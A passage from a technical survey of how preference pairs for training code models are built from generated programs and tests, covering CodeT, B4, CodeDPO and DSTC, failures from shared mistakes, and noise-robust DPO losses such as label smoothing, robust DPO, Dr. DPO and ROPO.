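When a program has to pass every test, adding tests can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. Program C, which is correct but uses the wrong function name, stays rejected however many tests are added. Only removing or loosening the faulty test, or stating the required name in the problem, would fix this error.

Suppose we add two tests to the character-removal suite. The first uses the string `"banana"` and the character `"a"`, and program B fails it. The second uses `"hello"` and `"z"`, and its expected output is `"hello"` because the reference solution returns the string unchanged. The problem description doesn't cover a missing character. Program E is correct whenever the character occurs but raises an error otherwise, so it passed the old suite and fails the new one.

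| Pair | What the pair is | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | correct over wrong | possible | possible |
| A over B | correct over wrong | impossible | possible |
| B over C | reversed | possible | impossible |
| B over D | tied, both wrong | possible | impossible |
| A over C | tied, both correct | possible | possible |
| E over D | correct over wrong | possible | impossible |
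| A over E | tied, both correct | impossible | possible |

The `"banana"` test removes two bad pairs and adds a very useful one. A and B differ only in which second occurrence they delete, so a preference for A over B trains the model on the exact step that B gets wrong. The `"hello"` test removes a sound pair and adds a tied one. If some other wrong program still passed the new suite, the pipeline could also rank it above E, creating a reversed pair.

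On problems that the model can't solve, a stronger suite mainly removes pairs. In the earlier example with eight wrong programs, the weak suite passed at least one 83 percent of the time. At AutoCode's rate of 3.7 percent, that falls to 26 percent. The dataset gets smaller, but most of the lost pairs are ones whose chosen program was wrong.

These methods all depend on a trusted reference solution. EvalPlus, CodeContests+ and HardTests use it to produce the expected outputs, and Rajan's repairs use it to choose which new tests to keep. HardTests leaves out about a third of the contest problems that He and colleagues collected because they had no known correct solution. In *PLUM*, GPT-4 wrote the reference solution, so each added input on which that solution was wrong would produce another test that fails correct programs.

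## Using agreement between generated programs and tests

Many programming instructions come without a trusted reference solution to supply expected outputs. A pipeline can still have a model write many programs and many tests for the same problem, then run every program on every test. Any program or test may be wrong, and mutual agreement means judging both from the resulting table of passes and fails.

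Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, illustrate the difficulty with four programs and five tests for a function that adds two numbers:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| Program 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| Program 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| Program 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 |

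Programs 1 and 2 are correct, and Tests 4 and 5 expect wrong outputs, but the pipeline has no information about which programs and tests are correct. If it requires a program to pass every test, it rejects all four programs. If it picks the program that passes the most tests, it picks Program 3, which is wrong and ranks first only because of the two faulty tests.

Faulty tests can outnumber correct ones. In their simulations, Chen, Hong and colleagues assumed that 30 percent of tests were correct, based on measurements of CodeGen, an early open code model. At that rate, a correct program would fail about 70 percent of the tests.

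### Grouping programs that pass the same tests

In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented a way to choose a program from such a table. To generate tests, they prompted the model to continue from a function header with an empty body, a comment about checking the function and the word `assert`. For each HumanEval problem, they sampled 100 continuations and kept up to five tests from each, for a maximum of 500. The same model also wrote 100 programs for each problem.

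CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. In the table above, Programs 1 and 2 form a group with a score of 2 × 3 = 6. Program 3 scores 1 × 4 = 4 and Program 4 scores 1 × 2 = 2, so CodeT chooses one of the correct programs.

This works if correct programs agree with each other and wrong ones don't. All correct programs should give the same outputs and therefore pass the same tests, while wrong programs should fall into many small groups because their bugs differ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that two wrong programs rarely pass the same set of tests by chance, and that the model samples programs and tests independently.

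One HumanEval problem asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. In one run, 61 correct programs passed the same 218 tests, while 30 programs that mishandled a number equal to the threshold passed 226. Choosing the program that passed the most tests would therefore select a wrong one. CodeT instead multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, which gives the correct group a score of 13,298 and the other group 6,780.

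With OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by a single chosen program from 47.0 to 65.8 percent. An earlier method that grouped programs by their outputs and chose the largest group reached 55.1 percent, so the tests' expected outputs added useful information. On the hardest APPS problems, CodeT raised the share only from 1.8 to 2.2 percent.

### When agreement identifies the right program

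Chen, Hong and colleagues worked out when such rules succeed. Their model of the table has four unknown rates: the share of programs that are correct, the share of tests that are correct, the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and the chance that it passes a wrong test. Correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one, so they all belong to one group. Choosing a program therefore means identifying that group.

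For each group, their method, B4, calculates how well the table fits the assumption that this group is correct and all other programs are wrong. The score multiplies four Beta functions:

$$
\mathrm{B}(n_1+1,\,m_1-n_1+1)\;\mathrm{B}(n_0+1,\,m_0-n_0+\beta_0)\;\mathrm{B}(n_x+\alpha,\,N-n_x+1)\;\mathrm{B}(n_y+\alpha,\,M-n_y+1)
$$

- $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of programs and tests.
- $n_x$ is the number of programs in the group, and $n_y$ the number of tests they pass.
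- $m_1$ is the number of times a program outside the group ran on a test that the group passes, and $n_1$ is how many of those runs passed.
- $m_0$ and $n_0$ are the same counts for tests that the group fails.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta_0$ are settings that express beliefs about the unknown rates.
- $\mathrm{B}(s,t)=\int_0^1 z^{s-1}(1-z)^{t-1}\,dz$ is the Beta function. It averages the probability of the observed counts over the possible values of an unknown rate.

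A large $\alpha$ favours explanations in which more programs and tests are correct, much like CodeT's score. A large $\beta_0$ reflects the assumption that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, because a program would have to make the same mistake that the test expects. Chen, Hong and colleagues checked this on HumanEval with trusted solutions and found that the rate at which wrong programs passed wrong tests was close to zero for most problems. The rate at which wrong programs passed correct tests varied widely.

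In the table above, suppose Programs 1 and 2 are correct. Then Tests 1 to 3 are correct too, and the other two programs passed these tests in 3 of 6 runs and the wrong tests in 3 of 4. With both settings at 10, the B4 score for this assumption is $1.20\times10^{-12}$. The score is about a tenth of that if Program 3 is assumed correct instead, and about a thousandth if Program 4 is, so B4 also selects Programs 1 and 2.

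This choice is the best possible if the assumptions hold and the settings match the true distributions of the four rates. In practice nobody knows those distributions, so B4 only approximates the best choice.

The analysis also shows that the simpler rule of counting the tests each program passes becomes more reliable with more correct tests, because wrong programs keep failing some of them. But it becomes less reliable with more wrong programs, because each additional one might pass more tests than the correct programs do.

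With many samples, CodeT chooses a correct program if the share of programs that are correct, multiplied by the number of tests they pass, exceeds the same product for every group of wrong programs. For example, suppose 20 percent of programs are correct and pass 10 tests, while 15 percent share a bug and pass 12. The products are 2.0 and 1.8, so CodeT chooses a correct program. If 18 percent share the bug, the second product rises to 2.16 and CodeT chooses a buggy program. In that case, sampling more programs makes CodeT more likely to choose a buggy one.

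Chen, Hong and colleagues compared the rules on problems where some but fewer than half of the generated programs were correct. The table gives the percentage of these problems that each rule's selected program solved, with $\alpha=10^3$ and $\beta_0=10^5$ for B4.

| Problems and model | Random program | Most tests passed | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, StarCoder | 15.0 | 16.3 | 38.9 | 44.8 |
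| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 24.7 | 33.7 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| MBPP, Codex | 23.9 | 46.4 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| APPS competition level, Codex | 7.0 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 24.0 |

B4 achieved an average relative improvement of 12 percent over CodeT across all the combinations tested. It did not give the best result in every case, and its result for DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval rose from 31.3 to 35.5 percent when $\beta_0$ was ten times smaller. A pipeline without trusted labels has no direct way to find the better value of $\beta_0$.

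B4 also simplifies by assuming that the programs in a group are either all correct or all wrong. A wrong program could end up in the correct group because no test catches its bug, and an exact calculation would allow for this. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, derived the exact calculation and applied it to 807 stored tables under three default settings. It did not change the choice in any of the 2,421 comparisons, or in 4,035 comparisons on a separate archive. A more exact calculation on the same table therefore seems to offer little, and improvements have to come from the settings or from new evidence.

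### Scoring programs and tests together

All of these experiments concern selecting one program as an answer. Preference data also needs a rejected program, so a ranking of all the programs helps. In *CodeDPO*, Zhang and colleagues produce one by adapting PageRank, which ranks a web page by the rank of the pages linking to it. A program scores higher when it passes high-scoring tests, and a test scores higher when high-scoring programs pass it.

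Every program $c_i$ and test $t_j$ starts with a score of 1. With $L_{ij}=1$ if program $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise, the scores in round $k$ are

$$
\begin{aligned}
S_k(c_i)&=(1-d)\,S_{k-1}(c_i)+d\sum_j L_{ij}\,S_{k-1}(t_j),\\
S_k(t_j)&=(1-d)\,S_{k-1}(t_j)+d\sum_i L_{ij}\,S_{k-1}(c_i).
\end{aligned}
$$

The number $d$ controls how much of the old score each round replaces. Zhang and colleagues use $d=0.85$ and 10 rounds, with 15 programs and 15 tests per problem.

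After one round, programs are ranked by how many tests they pass, because all tests began with equal scores. From the second round on, tests that more programs pass carry more weight. A test that every program passes gets the highest weight but adds the same amount to every program's score, so it doesn't affect their order. A test with a wrong expected output gets little weight if few programs pass it, and in that case the method should improve on counting passes.

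But few programs pass a correct test that catches a common bug, so the method gives that test little weight too. The number of passes alone doesn't show whether a test is difficult or faulty.

CodeDPO's scores also don't directly reward programs for behaving alike. In the table of four programs, Program 3 leads Programs 1 and 2 by 8.27 to 7.29 after two rounds and stays ahead in later rounds. CodeDPO therefore wrongly ranks Program 3 above Programs 1 and 2, as counting passes does, while CodeT and B4 choose correctly.

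The ranking did better on real programs than this example suggests. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each rule's ranking of programs correlated with the programs' accuracy on HumanEval's own tests. The table extends the earlier comparison of pairing rules, which gives the percentage of HumanEval problems that each trained model solved. It adds these correlations (1 would be perfect agreement), CodeDPO's score and a second model.

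| How the pipeline chose pairs | Rank correlation | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | MagiCoder-S-DS-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 31.5 | 73.2 |
| Two programs at random | – | 21.3 | – |
| Passes all generated tests or not | 0.61 | 34.8 | 76.2 |
| Number of tests passed | 0.77 | 37.2 | 78.7 |
| CodeT's score | – | – | 76.2 |
| CodeDPO's score | 0.86 | 42.1 | 83.5 |

Requiring programs to pass every generated test gave the least reliable labels, as expected when some tests are wrong. CodeT's score did no better than that rule with the larger model on HumanEval, although it was three points ahead on HumanEval+. Zhang and colleagues attribute CodeT's weak performance to the small sample. CodeT normally groups 100 programs, and 15 may form only a few small groups.

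More samples helped the paper's own method up to a point. The correlation was 0.74 with 5 programs and 5 tests, 0.86 with 15 of each, and barely higher with 50. Using 15 samples and ten rounds kept the process affordable. Building the dataset of 93,000 correctness pairs and 21,000 speed pairs cost almost $80.

Only part of the gain comes from better labels. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote the programs, and the models trained on them were different and often much smaller. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model only imitated the highest-ranked programs, with no rejected ones, it solved 39.0 percent of HumanEval, which is most of the improvement from 31.5 to 42.1 percent. Some of that improvement still comes from the ranking, because it selected the programs to imitate.

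The comparison between rules is fairer because the same model wrote the candidate programs. Still, the difference between 37.2 and 42.1 percent on HumanEval is eight problems. The gap was larger on HumanEval+ (31.1 versus 38.0 percent).

*GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same calculation but keeps the scores between 0 and 1, so a program's score is roughly the weighted share of tests it passes. It uses these scores only to rank programs when answering new problems. For training data, it runs a reference solution to correct the expected outputs and discards any program that fails the corrected tests.

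### Choosing a test along with each program

*DSTC* takes its programs and tests from the model in training, so it gets no help from a stronger one. Liu and colleagues have the model write several programs and tests for each instruction, run every combination, and apply four rules:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. The chosen test is the hardest one that the chosen program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
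3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests among those that fail the rejected test.

The hard test makes it less likely that the chosen program has an obvious bug. Nearly every program passes the easy test, so that test is probably sound, and the rejected program is less likely to have failed because of a test error. For DPO, the pipeline drops an instruction if it cannot make all four choices.

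For the table of four programs, the rules give Program 3 as the chosen program and Program 4 as the rejected one. Both programs are wrong, so the pair is tied. The chosen test is Test 5, the hardest test that Program 3 passes, but it is faulty. The rejected test is Test 2, which three programs pass.

Liu and colleagues then join each program to its test. The chosen answer consists of the chosen program, a sentence saying that the code should satisfy certain assertions, and the chosen test. The rejected answer joins the rejected program and test in the same way. The chosen code passes its test and the rejected code fails its test, so the label is correct for the joined text whatever the test expects.

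Agreement between a generated program and a generated test shows only that the two are consistent, so the chosen program may still be incorrect. If both contain the same mistake, the program passes the test, and training still makes the faulty program more probable.

To measure the pairs themselves, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model with 236 billion parameters, write separate tests for programs by Starcoder2-15b-instruct. They report the share of chosen programs that passed, the share of rejected programs that passed and the share of pairs in which only the chosen program passed. These three figures determine all four types of pair:

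| | Baseline pairs | DSTC pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program correct | 45.1% | 51.9% |
| Rejected program correct | 23.1% | 16.7% |
| Correct over wrong | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| Both correct | 45.1 − 26.2 = 18.9% | 51.9 − 36.9 = 15.0% |
| Reversed | 23.1 − 18.9 = 4.2% | 16.7 − 15.0 = 1.7% |
| Both wrong | 50.7% | 46.4% |

Subtracting the correctly ordered pairs from all pairs with a correct chosen program leaves the pairs in which both programs are correct. Any other pair with a correct rejected program must be reversed. Reversed pairs fell from 4.2 to 1.7 percent, and tied pairs fell from 69.6 to 61.4 percent.

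The paper's text wrongly describes 36.9 percent as the share of pairs in which both programs pass or both fail. The table defines that figure as the share in which only the chosen program passes. Ties make up well over half of the data, so the text understates them.

The improvement is real but limited, and nearly half of the pairs still contain two programs labeled wrong. Some of those programs may be correct, because a model also wrote the tests used to label them.

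### How well DSTC's pairs train a model

Liu and colleagues trained Starcoder2-15b-instruct on both sets of pairs with DPO and KTO. The scores are the percentage of problems the model solved on its first attempt. BigCodeBench is a benchmark of tasks that use many different software libraries, and its column shows scores on the version with detailed function descriptions.

| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
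|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 60.9 | 45.1 |
| DPO, baseline data | 62.2 | 62.2 | 46.6 |
| DPO, DSTC data | 66.5 | 61.9 | 47.5 |
| KTO, baseline data | 54.3 | 61.2 | 46.6 |
| KTO, DSTC data | 66.5 | 61.4 | 47.1 |

After DPO training on DSTC's data, the model solved seven more of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. Training on the baseline data brought no gain with DPO, and with KTO the model solved 13 fewer problems. This loss suggests that training on poor labels can be worse than no preference training, although the same data slightly improved scores on MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

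On MBPP+, ordinary DPO was slightly ahead of DSTC. Liu and colleagues report one score per configuration, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between training runs. A single run is not enough to support a difference of seven problems on a small benchmark.

They also removed each half of the method in turn. Without the joined tests, the model scored 65.2 percent on HumanEval+, only two problems below the full method, and did slightly better than the full method on MBPP+. Without the four selection rules, it scored 62.2 percent on HumanEval+, the same as the untrained model. The paper concludes that both halves are necessary, but these results support the need for the selection rules much more than the need to join code with tests.

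The full method also raised DeepSeek-Coder-33b-instruct's score on HumanEval+ from 70.1 to 72.0 percent, a gain of three problems. The model's score on the version of BigCodeBench with plain instructions fell from 42.0 to 41.0 percent.

### When programs and tests share a mistake

All these methods treat agreement as evidence of correctness. This fails when a model misunderstands a problem in the same way when writing both the programs and the tests.

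The task of removing the first and last occurrences of a character shows how. Suppose a model writes five programs. P and Q are correct, while X, Y and Z delete the first two occurrences instead. It also writes four tests, one of which expects the output of the buggy programs:

| Test | P and Q (correct) | X, Y and Z (shared bug) |
|---|---|---|
| `"hello"`, `"l"` gives `"heo"` | pass | pass |
| `"PHP"`, `"P"` gives `"H"` | pass | pass |
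| `"banana"`, `"a"` gives `"bnan"` (correct) | pass | fail |
| `"banana"`, `"a"` gives `"bnna"` (wrong) | fail | pass |

Every program passes three tests, so counting passes gives a tie. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, so the correct group scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the buggy group scores 3 × 3 = 9.

CodeDPO's scores also separate the groups the wrong way. With $d=0.85$ and both equations updated at once, every program has 2.70 after the first round. The first two tests have 4.40 each because all five programs pass them. The correct `"banana"` test has 1.85 from two programs, and the wrong one has 2.70 from three. The second round gives

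$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P, Q:}\quad &0.15\times2.70+0.85\times(4.40+4.40+1.85)=9.46,\\
\text{X, Y, Z:}\quad &0.15\times2.70+0.85\times(4.40+4.40+2.70)=10.18.
\end{aligned}
$$

The buggy programs increase the weight of the wrong test, which then increases their scores. After ten rounds they lead by about 10 percent. The sample code in *CodeDPO*, unlike its equations, updates the tests before the programs, but the buggy programs still lead, by 9.93 to 9.20 after one round. Zhang and colleagues discard pairs with nearly equal scores, so whether this pair enters the data depends on their threshold.

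B4 favours the wrong answer more strongly. With $\alpha=\beta_0=10$, its odds for the buggy group are about 139 to 1, and with $\alpha=10^3$ and $\beta_0=10^4$, they are about nine million to 1. Its assumption that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests is false here, because all three buggy programs pass the wrong test.

Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that misread problems can break this assumption. They suggest a larger $\beta_0$ in such cases, but that means assuming that wrong programs pass wrong tests even less often, so $\beta_0$ should be smaller instead. In this example, even lowering both settings to 1 leaves odds of about 11 to 1 in favor of the buggy group.

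DSTC's rules fail in another way. The easiest test that at least one program fails is the wrong `"banana"` test, because three programs pass it and only two pass the correct one. Only P and Q fail it, and both are correct, so the rejected program is always correct. The chosen program depends on how the pipeline breaks the tie in pass counts. If it breaks ties at random, three-fifths of the pairs are reversed and the rest compare correct programs.

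No calculation on the passes and fails alone can solve this, because the table would look the same if X, Y and Z were correct and the `"bnna"` test were right. Methods that prefer the larger group rely on the assumption that correct programs outnumber any single kind of wrong one.

A weak test suite mostly causes ties, but a mistake shared by the generated programs and tests can reverse a preference pair. A reversal requires two wrong verdicts, and the same faulty test can produce both by passing the buggy program and failing the correct one.

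*CodeT* reports real cases of this kind. For 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems, an earlier OpenAI model, code-cushman-001, wrote at least one correct program, but CodeT ranked an incorrect one first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about 20 percent of these failures to unclear descriptions, missed corner cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description.

One problem asks for an array sorted in ascending or descending order depending on the "sum( first index value, last index value)". This means adding the first and last values, but four programs added every value in the array. Those four passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. CodeT scores a group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, so it ranked the wrong group higher, 552 to 474. Ranking by tests passed alone would have put the correct group first.

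In Liu and colleagues' data, 1.7 percent of pairs were reversed, which suggests that shared mistakes seldom put a correct program below a wrong one there. But another model wrote the tests used to calculate that figure, and an unclear instruction could mislead both models. Pairs with two wrong programs were more common, and some of them may also reflect shared mistakes, in cases where no correct program was available to reject.

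### Bringing in other evidence

Having another model write the tests can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a second model adds one correct test for the character-removal problem that P and Q pass and X, Y and Z fail. P and Q now lead by four passes to three, and by 11.16 to 10.18 in CodeDPO's scores after two rounds. CodeT's score still favours the buggy group by 9 to 8 and would favour P and Q only after a second such test.

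Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried this by giving four other models tests from code-davinci-002 instead of their own:

| Model that wrote the programs | HumanEval, own tests | HumanEval, other tests | MBPP, own tests | MBPP, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 44.5 | 47.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| code-davinci-001 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 64.3 |
| InCoder-6B | 20.6 | 26.8 | 34.4 | 50.3 |
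| CodeGen-Mono-16B | 36.7 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 60.0 |

All four models improved, especially the two from outside OpenAI. This doesn't prove that independent mistakes caused the gain, because code-davinci-002 also wrote more accurate tests. Separating the two effects would require a second model that is no better than the first. Different models can also share mistakes, and changing the model may not help when the description is ambiguous.

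Another approach is to get the expected outputs from more than one source, so that a test doesn't inherit the bugs of a single generated program. *DuET* (2026) takes a weighted vote over the outputs of generated code and the outputs a language model predicts by working through pseudocode. This should help with slips in the code, such as a wrong index, but it is less likely to help if the model misread the problem before writing the code and pseudocode.

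*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement to filter tests instead of choosing a program. The model first checks its programs with a series of questions and generates tests repeatedly to find ones that converge. The paper acknowledges that these checks don't guarantee correctness, so the method then runs the programs and tests against each other and discards tests that appear invalid. In the character-removal example, however, agreement would favour the wrong `"banana"` test over the correct one.

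*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) groups programs by symbolic equivalence, which compares their logic instead of their results on generated tests. This can separate programs whose differences the tests miss. It also avoids the computation needed to write many tests, which matters on long problems. For its comparison with CodeT, the paper reduced the number of test-writing samples from 100 on HumanEval+ to 20 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. But programs X, Y and Z would still be grouped together and outnumber P and Q.

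Cai describes several recent systems that add information from outside the table. ZeroCoder trains a program writer and a test writer together, and can optionally use a small set of labelled examples to reset B4's assumptions as the models change. This can correct a general bias, such as too much trust in large groups, but it can't determine which group is right on a particular unlabelled problem. ExPairT-LLM asks a language model new questions about pairs of programs. BACE improves its programs and tests over several rounds but keeps the problem's example inputs and outputs fixed, so that the programs and tests can't end up agreeing on a shared mistake.

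Fixed examples are useful only if they separate the competing groups of programs. All five programs pass the three tests that MBPP supplies for the character-removal problem, so those tests don't separate the groups. A pipeline could look for an input on which the largest groups disagree, here `"banana"`, and ask a person for the correct output. If it can't get an answer, it can drop the problem, since both groups have enough support to make either label doubtful.

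## How DPO responds to mislabelled pairs

Better tests and agreement checks still leave some wrong labels in the data, but a developer can also change the training loss so that these labels do less harm. Most research on such losses concerns answers to ordinary prompts rather than programs. It treats a mistake as a random flip, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers with a probability called the flip rate.

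### Why a wrong label gets a large update

The quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss is called the margin. With the margin written as $m$, the loss for a single pair is

$$
L(y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,].
$$

A negative margin means that training has moved the model toward the rejected program relative to the chosen one. The derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so the chain rule gives

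$$
\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr].
$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight, which approaches 1 when the model strongly favours the rejected program.

The reversed pair in the character-removal problem ranks B, which has the bug, above C, which is correct but uses the wrong function name. If the model has already learned from other problems to look for the last occurrence of a character, this pair might have a margin of −2, which gives it a weight of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. A sound pair with a margin of +2 has a weight of 0.12. If their gradients are otherwise the same size, the reversed pair changes the model about as much as seven such sound pairs.

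Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *ROPO* that this weighting can amplify noise. But DPO also relies on it to correct a model that is wrong. A large negative margin shows that the model and the label disagree, not which of them is wrong.

The effect can grow during training, as the model forms stronger preferences. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Pythia-2.8B with DPO for three passes through a set of safety preferences. Most of the gradient came from a shrinking share of the pairs in each batch, while accuracy on validation pairs levelled off or fell.

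### What random flips do to the learned preference

Liang and colleagues worked out what DPO learns from randomly flipped labels. Let $P$ be the true probability that answer 1 beats answer 2, and let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate. The label favours answer 1 if that is the true preference and no flip occurs, or if the true preference is the opposite and a flip occurs. The total probability is

$$
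P(1-\varepsilon)+(1-P)\varepsilon=P+(1-2P)\varepsilon .
$$

The average DPO loss is lowest when the model's preferences match the label frequencies, so the model learns those frequencies. With a flip rate of 0.18, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.76 and a true preference of 1 becomes 0.82, while a preference of 0.5 doesn't change. Random flips at a rate below 0.5 make the model less confident but never reverse its preference.

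When a correct program is compared with a wrong one, $P$ should be close to 1. With 18 percent of labels flipped, training settles at the margin where $\sigma(m)=0.82$, which is $\log(0.82/0.18)$, or about 1.5. The sound and flipped pairs have equal and opposite effects on the margin at that point, because the sound pairs are 82 percent of the data with a weight of 0.18 each, and the flipped pairs are 18 percent with a weight of 0.82 each.

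This result assumes unlimited data, so that many similar pairs average out the flips. A stored dataset is limited, and a large model can memorize its labels, including the wrong ones. When Liang and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the labels in TL;DR, a collection of summaries of online posts, DPO's results got worse with further training. GPT-4 preferred Mistral-7B's summaries to the dataset's chosen ones 56.8 percent of the time after one pass through the data and 48.6 percent after three, counting a tie as half.

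### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed a simple adjustment in 2023 called conservative DPO. It mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite order:

$$
L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w).
$$

This is a form of label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that it lowers every pair's weight from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$. The weight reaches zero when the margin $m$ is $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is about 1.5 at a flip rate of 0.18. At larger margins the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin.

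Smoothing limits how strongly the model can learn any single label, but it doesn't undo flips. If 18 percent of the labels are flipped, the flips already lower the learned preference to 0.82, and smoothing at the same rate lowers it again to $0.82^2+0.18^2$, or about 0.70. The margin falls from 1.5 to 0.87.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO loss is

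$$
L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.
$$

At a flip rate of 0.18, the corrected loss is about 1.28 times the loss for the recorded order minus 0.28 times the loss for the opposite order. On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the flipped labels.

To see why, let $L_+$ be the DPO loss for the true order of a pair and $L_-$ the loss for the reverse. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average robust loss is

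$$
\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)L_+-\varepsilon L_-\bigr]+\varepsilon\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)L_--\varepsilon L_+\bigr]}{1-2\varepsilon}
=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_+=L_+ .
$$

The terms in $L_-$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. The average therefore equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels, so the robust loss is an unbiased estimate of it.

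For example, a pair with a margin of 2 in the true order has a clean loss of 0.13. At a flip rate of 0.18, its robust loss is −0.44 if the label is right and 2.69 if it is flipped. The average of these two values, weighted by 0.82 and 0.18, is 0.13, the same as the clean loss.

The individual values are much further from that average than ordinary DPO losses would be. For a given pair, the variance of the robust loss across random flips is

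$$
\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(L_+-L_-)^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2},
$$

which is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times the variance of the ordinary loss on the same noisy labels. The factor is 2.4 at a flip rate of 0.18, 6.25 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4. At 0.5 the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

Chowdhury and colleagues' error bounds imply the same factor for the amount of data, with robust DPO on noisy labels needing roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean ones. Their guarantee for the trained model's performance covers a simplified class of models and requires the starting model's answers to vary enough to inform every parameter. For neural networks, part of their error bound remains no matter how much data is used.

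Robust DPO also changes the gradient weights, in the opposite direction from smoothing. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to every weight, or 0.28 in this example:

| Margin | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (model strongly disagrees with the label) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 4 (model strongly agrees) | 0.02 | −0.16 | 0.30 |

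Robust DPO fits each label more strongly than standard DPO does, including the wrong ones. It relies on similar pairs with opposite labels to offset this. Without such pairs, training has no natural stopping point, because the weight on each pair never falls below 0.28 and the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows.

### Giving conflicting pairs less weight

Other methods treat a strong conflict between the model and the label as a sign that the label may be wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, which replaces the average loss with

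$$
-\beta'\log\Bigl(\text{average of }\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\Bigr).
$$

The gradient of this loss multiplies each pair's usual weight by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$ and divides it by the average of that quantity. With $\beta'=1$, pairs with margins of −2 and +2 get equal weight, whereas ordinary DPO gives the conflicting pair, at −2, seven times the weight of the other. With $\beta'=0.5$, the conflicting pair gets only about a seventh of the other's weight. The method requires choosing $\beta'$ but not estimating the flip rate.

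ROPO limits the weight of conflicting pairs by adding a second term to the DPO loss. In Liang and colleagues' main setting, a pair with a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.98, and pairs with margins near zero have the largest weights. ROPO then alternates between training and discarding the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss. On TL;DR with Llama-2-7B, 60 percent of the discarded pairs had flipped labels, compared with about 34 percent when the pairs were selected using the ordinary DPO loss.

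Filtering by loss works better when the true preferences are clear. Liang and colleagues show that the ordinary DPO loss can separate clean labels from flipped ones only when the model's preferences are already close to their final values. If 30 percent of labels are flipped and the true preferences are 60 percent, the model's preferences must be within 4 percentage points of their final values. If the true preferences were certain, as they nearly are between a correct program and a wrong one, their formula would allow a gap of 20 points.

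ROPO also samples new answers for the prompts it has discarded and treats each one as worse than the stored answers. That would be a poor rule for code, because a new program might be correct and the stored ones wrong. A coding pipeline could instead run each new program on the tests.

In each batch, *CompassDPO* softly caps unusually high losses and, for the few pairs that conflict most with the model, mixes in the loss for the opposite order. The mixing starts only after 30 percent of training because early margins are unreliable. Without this delay, the method could do worse than DPO.

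### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually test these methods by flipping a known share of labels at random. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large complete the openings of movie reviews, and used a sentiment classifier to determine which completion was truly more positive. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them, with 40 percent of the labels flipped.

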